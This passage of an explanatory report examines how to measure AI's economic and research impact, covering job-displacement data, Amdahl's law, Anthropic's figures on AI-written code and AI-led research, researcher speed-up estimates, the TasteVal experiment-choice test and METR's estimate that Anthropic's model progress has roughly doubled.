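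There is no reason to expect jobs to disappear at the same rate as test scores rise, because there are many steps between an AI's ability and an employer's decision to do without a worker. Nobody could have used the employment data alone to work out how fast AI was improving, even for the recent period in which the payroll gap was clearly widening. The steady drift from 15 to 19 per cent is compatible with the improvement that actually occurred, but also with models that barely improved while more employers started using them.

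Part of the problem is that labour-market data lag behind AI capabilities. The latest version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper, published in March 2026, uses records that end in December 2024. At the pace METR measured for those years, the time horizon of the best models grew about tenfold between those dates. Payroll data arrive within about two months, but they still reflect AI that employers bought earlier and have had time to build into their work. The delay varies with how quickly each industry adopts AI, and it may shorten as AI gets easier to use, so an analyst can't correct for it by shifting the employment figures back by a fixed number of months. Companies that develop AI use their own models first, so changes in their work may appear well before changes in national statistics.

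The data are also too noisy to track models that improve every few months. The payroll gap widened by four points in 11 months. The American Community Survey's margin of error on a similar gap is about ±3.3 points, roughly as much as the payroll gap widened in nine months. The best automation rate on freelance projects grew more than sixfold in the same length of time. Uncertainty about causes is even larger, because adjusting for education halves the payroll gap and assuming a different trend can eliminate the estimated shortfall in white-collar jobs.

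Better data could reduce the delay and noise, but displacement would still have a ceiling. Once software does everything a bookkeeper's employer needs, a version 100 times as capable cannot displace the same bookkeeper again. Total displacement might continue to rise for years, because improvements could still spread to other occupations or make the software cheaper. It would then measure how much human work AI can do at an acceptable price, and it would stop rising when no such work was left.

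This makes displacement least informative about abilities far above human level. If an AI designed a vaccine that no team of scientists could have designed, it would not take that work from anyone.

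## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Companies that develop AI are a useful test case because they use their newest models before anyone else and keep detailed records of how their work changes. Much of that work is AI research, so the records can also show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

People often confuse four quantities: the share of a company's code that AI writes, the share of research that AI leads, how much faster AI makes human researchers, and how much faster the company's models improve as a result. AI can write more than 90 per cent of the code even when the pace of model improvement has barely changed.

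### Why automating 90 per cent of the work gives at most a tenfold gain

Suppose a research project takes ten days and AI makes nine days of the work instant. The project still takes one day, so researchers can finish ten times as many projects. The gain will stay at tenfold until something speeds up the last day's work as well. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast,

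speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s),

which can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f).

AI's share of the code can be much higher than its share of the work, because researchers also read, plan experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If coding takes five days of a ten-day project and AI does 90 per cent of it instantly, the project takes 5.5 days, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

### Anthropic's figures for code and research

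Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave an earlier figure of 80 per cent. In the example above, that increase would shorten the project from 6 days to 5.5. Daily code contributions per engineer were also more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing. Engineers now spend more of their time directing Claude and reviewing its code, and neither figure measures that work.

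Anthropic instead estimated the share of research using ratings from its own models. Its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, put the share of AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision at 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The percentage depends on what counts as leading, such as whether Claude leads when a person chooses the question and Claude does everything else. The increase is more reliable than the level if Anthropic used the same standard throughout.

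Even if the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads took no time, people would still have to do the other 74 per cent. Claude's share can therefore speed up the research as a whole by at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times. Any larger speed-up has to come from Claude's help with the research that people lead.

### How much faster researchers work

The simplest way to measure how much AI research is done by AI is to ask the researchers. Kwa (2026), in a research note for METR, cites an Anthropic survey from March in which the median respondent reported a fourfold increase in output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that by November staff were informally reporting a twelvefold speed-up.

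There are good reasons to distrust these answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". When METR timed open-source programmers in early 2025, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them by about 20 per cent.

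The models in that trial are now badly out of date, but the trial has become hard to repeat. METR (2026) found that many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI may help these developers most, so a trial without them would probably underestimate the speed-up.

Kwa instead tried to work out the speed-up from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa's simplest model is

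research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work has not changed, eight times as much code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much research.

This is more than Amdahl's law would allow. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, making half the work instant could at most double the number of projects, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa argues that they would not have produced eight times as much unless extra code could partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might test five ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one to test.

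The table shows the speed-up under different assumptions about how easily code can replace other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The middle column shows Kwa's results, and the last shows what the same equations give for the more recent 45-fold figure.

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up from 8 times as much code | Speed-up from 45 times as much code |
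|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| Moderately easily (σ = 1) | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The value of σ has little effect on the estimate of how fast researchers work when the eightfold figure is used, but changes it by a factor of more than three when the 45-fold figure is used. The newer figure therefore gives a much less precise estimate.

Both columns also depend on the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people now ask it for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. When Kwa adjusted for longer code and for AI helping less with the most important code, the estimate based on the eightfold figure fell to around 2. Kwa's overall estimate in July was about 2.5.

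METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

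Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, and writing unnecessary code could not improve anyone's result. But the figure of 1.8 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI, but if Opus 4.6 gave no help, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot also gave people a clear goal, whereas researchers often have to decide what is worth improving.

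### Choosing which experiments to run

As coding gets faster, choosing experiments becomes a larger part of the remaining work. TasteVal, the test on which Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI with 24 experts, measures this skill separately from coding. The person or model taking the test describes each experiment and interprets the results, while a separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code.

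In a sample task, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not use in the test itself, the test taker chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to have the lowest possible prediction loss, averaged across the languages. Zulu counts as much as German in the score but has only about 12 million tokens, so the test taker has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu text.

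Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. If a model needs 10 hours to reach a score that took an expert 20, it is twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempts by the experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Across the 20 models tested, the efficiency of the best has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

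Final scores, measured against the experts' results, have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two trends can differ because the last few improvements on a task take the longest. Suppose an expert has 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that is always five points ahead reaches 100 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, but it has only 105 after 40.

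Forecasts can depend heavily on which trend they use. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the estimated probability that better choices of experiment alone would lead to ever-faster progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation.

Opus 5.5's result is good evidence that AI can choose experiments well when the goal is clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of two other models fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The experts did not try this version and might have done worse too. The strongest experts checked how much results varied between identical runs before trusting a small improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

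Every component of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified appeared in the published literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so this is not evidence that AI is less original than the experts. But it does mean the test shows little about the kind of new idea that might change a field.

TasteVal also gives the test taker a problem to solve, so it does not measure the ability to choose one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which AI wrote from literature available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind on specific approaches. This method would penalise a good idea that nobody pursued. METR's staff directly assessed AI's designs for new evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

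### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

In November METR published an estimate of the overall speed-up at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

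METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is model scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. These have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

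The estimate also depends on which models are included. Including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so someone who could see only the released models would have found a smaller acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. If progress has doubled, it would then be running at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI's own contribution would be

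2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

The main rival explanation for the acceleration is a change in training methods. Epoch AI found that scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models, and this faster growth began well before Claude led much of Anthropic's research. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The published AECI scores also fit quite well with a single jump followed by a smaller acceleration, as dprkay suggested.

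The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. METR quotes the company's explanation that the information could help other developers move faster. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee on 4 December that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but will not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes the work hard for others to verify. METR's access makes its judgement more reliable than an outsider's guess, but nobody outside the two organisations can properly check the 80 per cent figure.

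Whether progress is slightly less or slightly more than twice as fast matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. The interval for AECI extends well below and well above two.

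In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was only slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Someone who read only the public version could easily have assumed a speed-up of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

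Doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up for researchers, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = labour speed-up^0.55 × increase in compute^0.45.

If compute stays the same, researchers have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. Cotra estimates that they have to work about ten times as fast. This estimate allows for the part of model improvement that comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly affect, and for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. It is close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff report, but much higher than Kwa's estimate from the code. Even if METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, the speed-up for individual researchers remains very uncertain.

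### What happened to jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic's workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate, according to Cotra. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions now make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. This resembles the pattern in the US payroll data, where employment has weakened for young people in exposed jobs. But a smaller share need not mean fewer junior hires. If a company goes from hiring 40 juniors among 100 new employees to 50 among 200, their share falls from 40 to 25 per cent even though it has hired ten more.

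By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, but their attention became the main limit. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues found that people were spending time on tools to monitor the agents, and that hiring managers were emphasising judgement and the ability to work independently more than before.

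The size of Anthropic's workforce did not reflect most of the change in Claude's ability in 2026. Between February and August, the share of research that Claude led rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent, while the company continued to hire. Some displacement may still have occurred, since Anthropic might have hired even more people without Claude. But it would never have hired 45 times as many engineers to write the extra code, much of which probably exists only because code is now cheap to produce.

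Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because it is expanding quickly and can use the time its staff save for more research. An insurance company with steady sales could need fewer programmers if the same model wrote the same share of its code.
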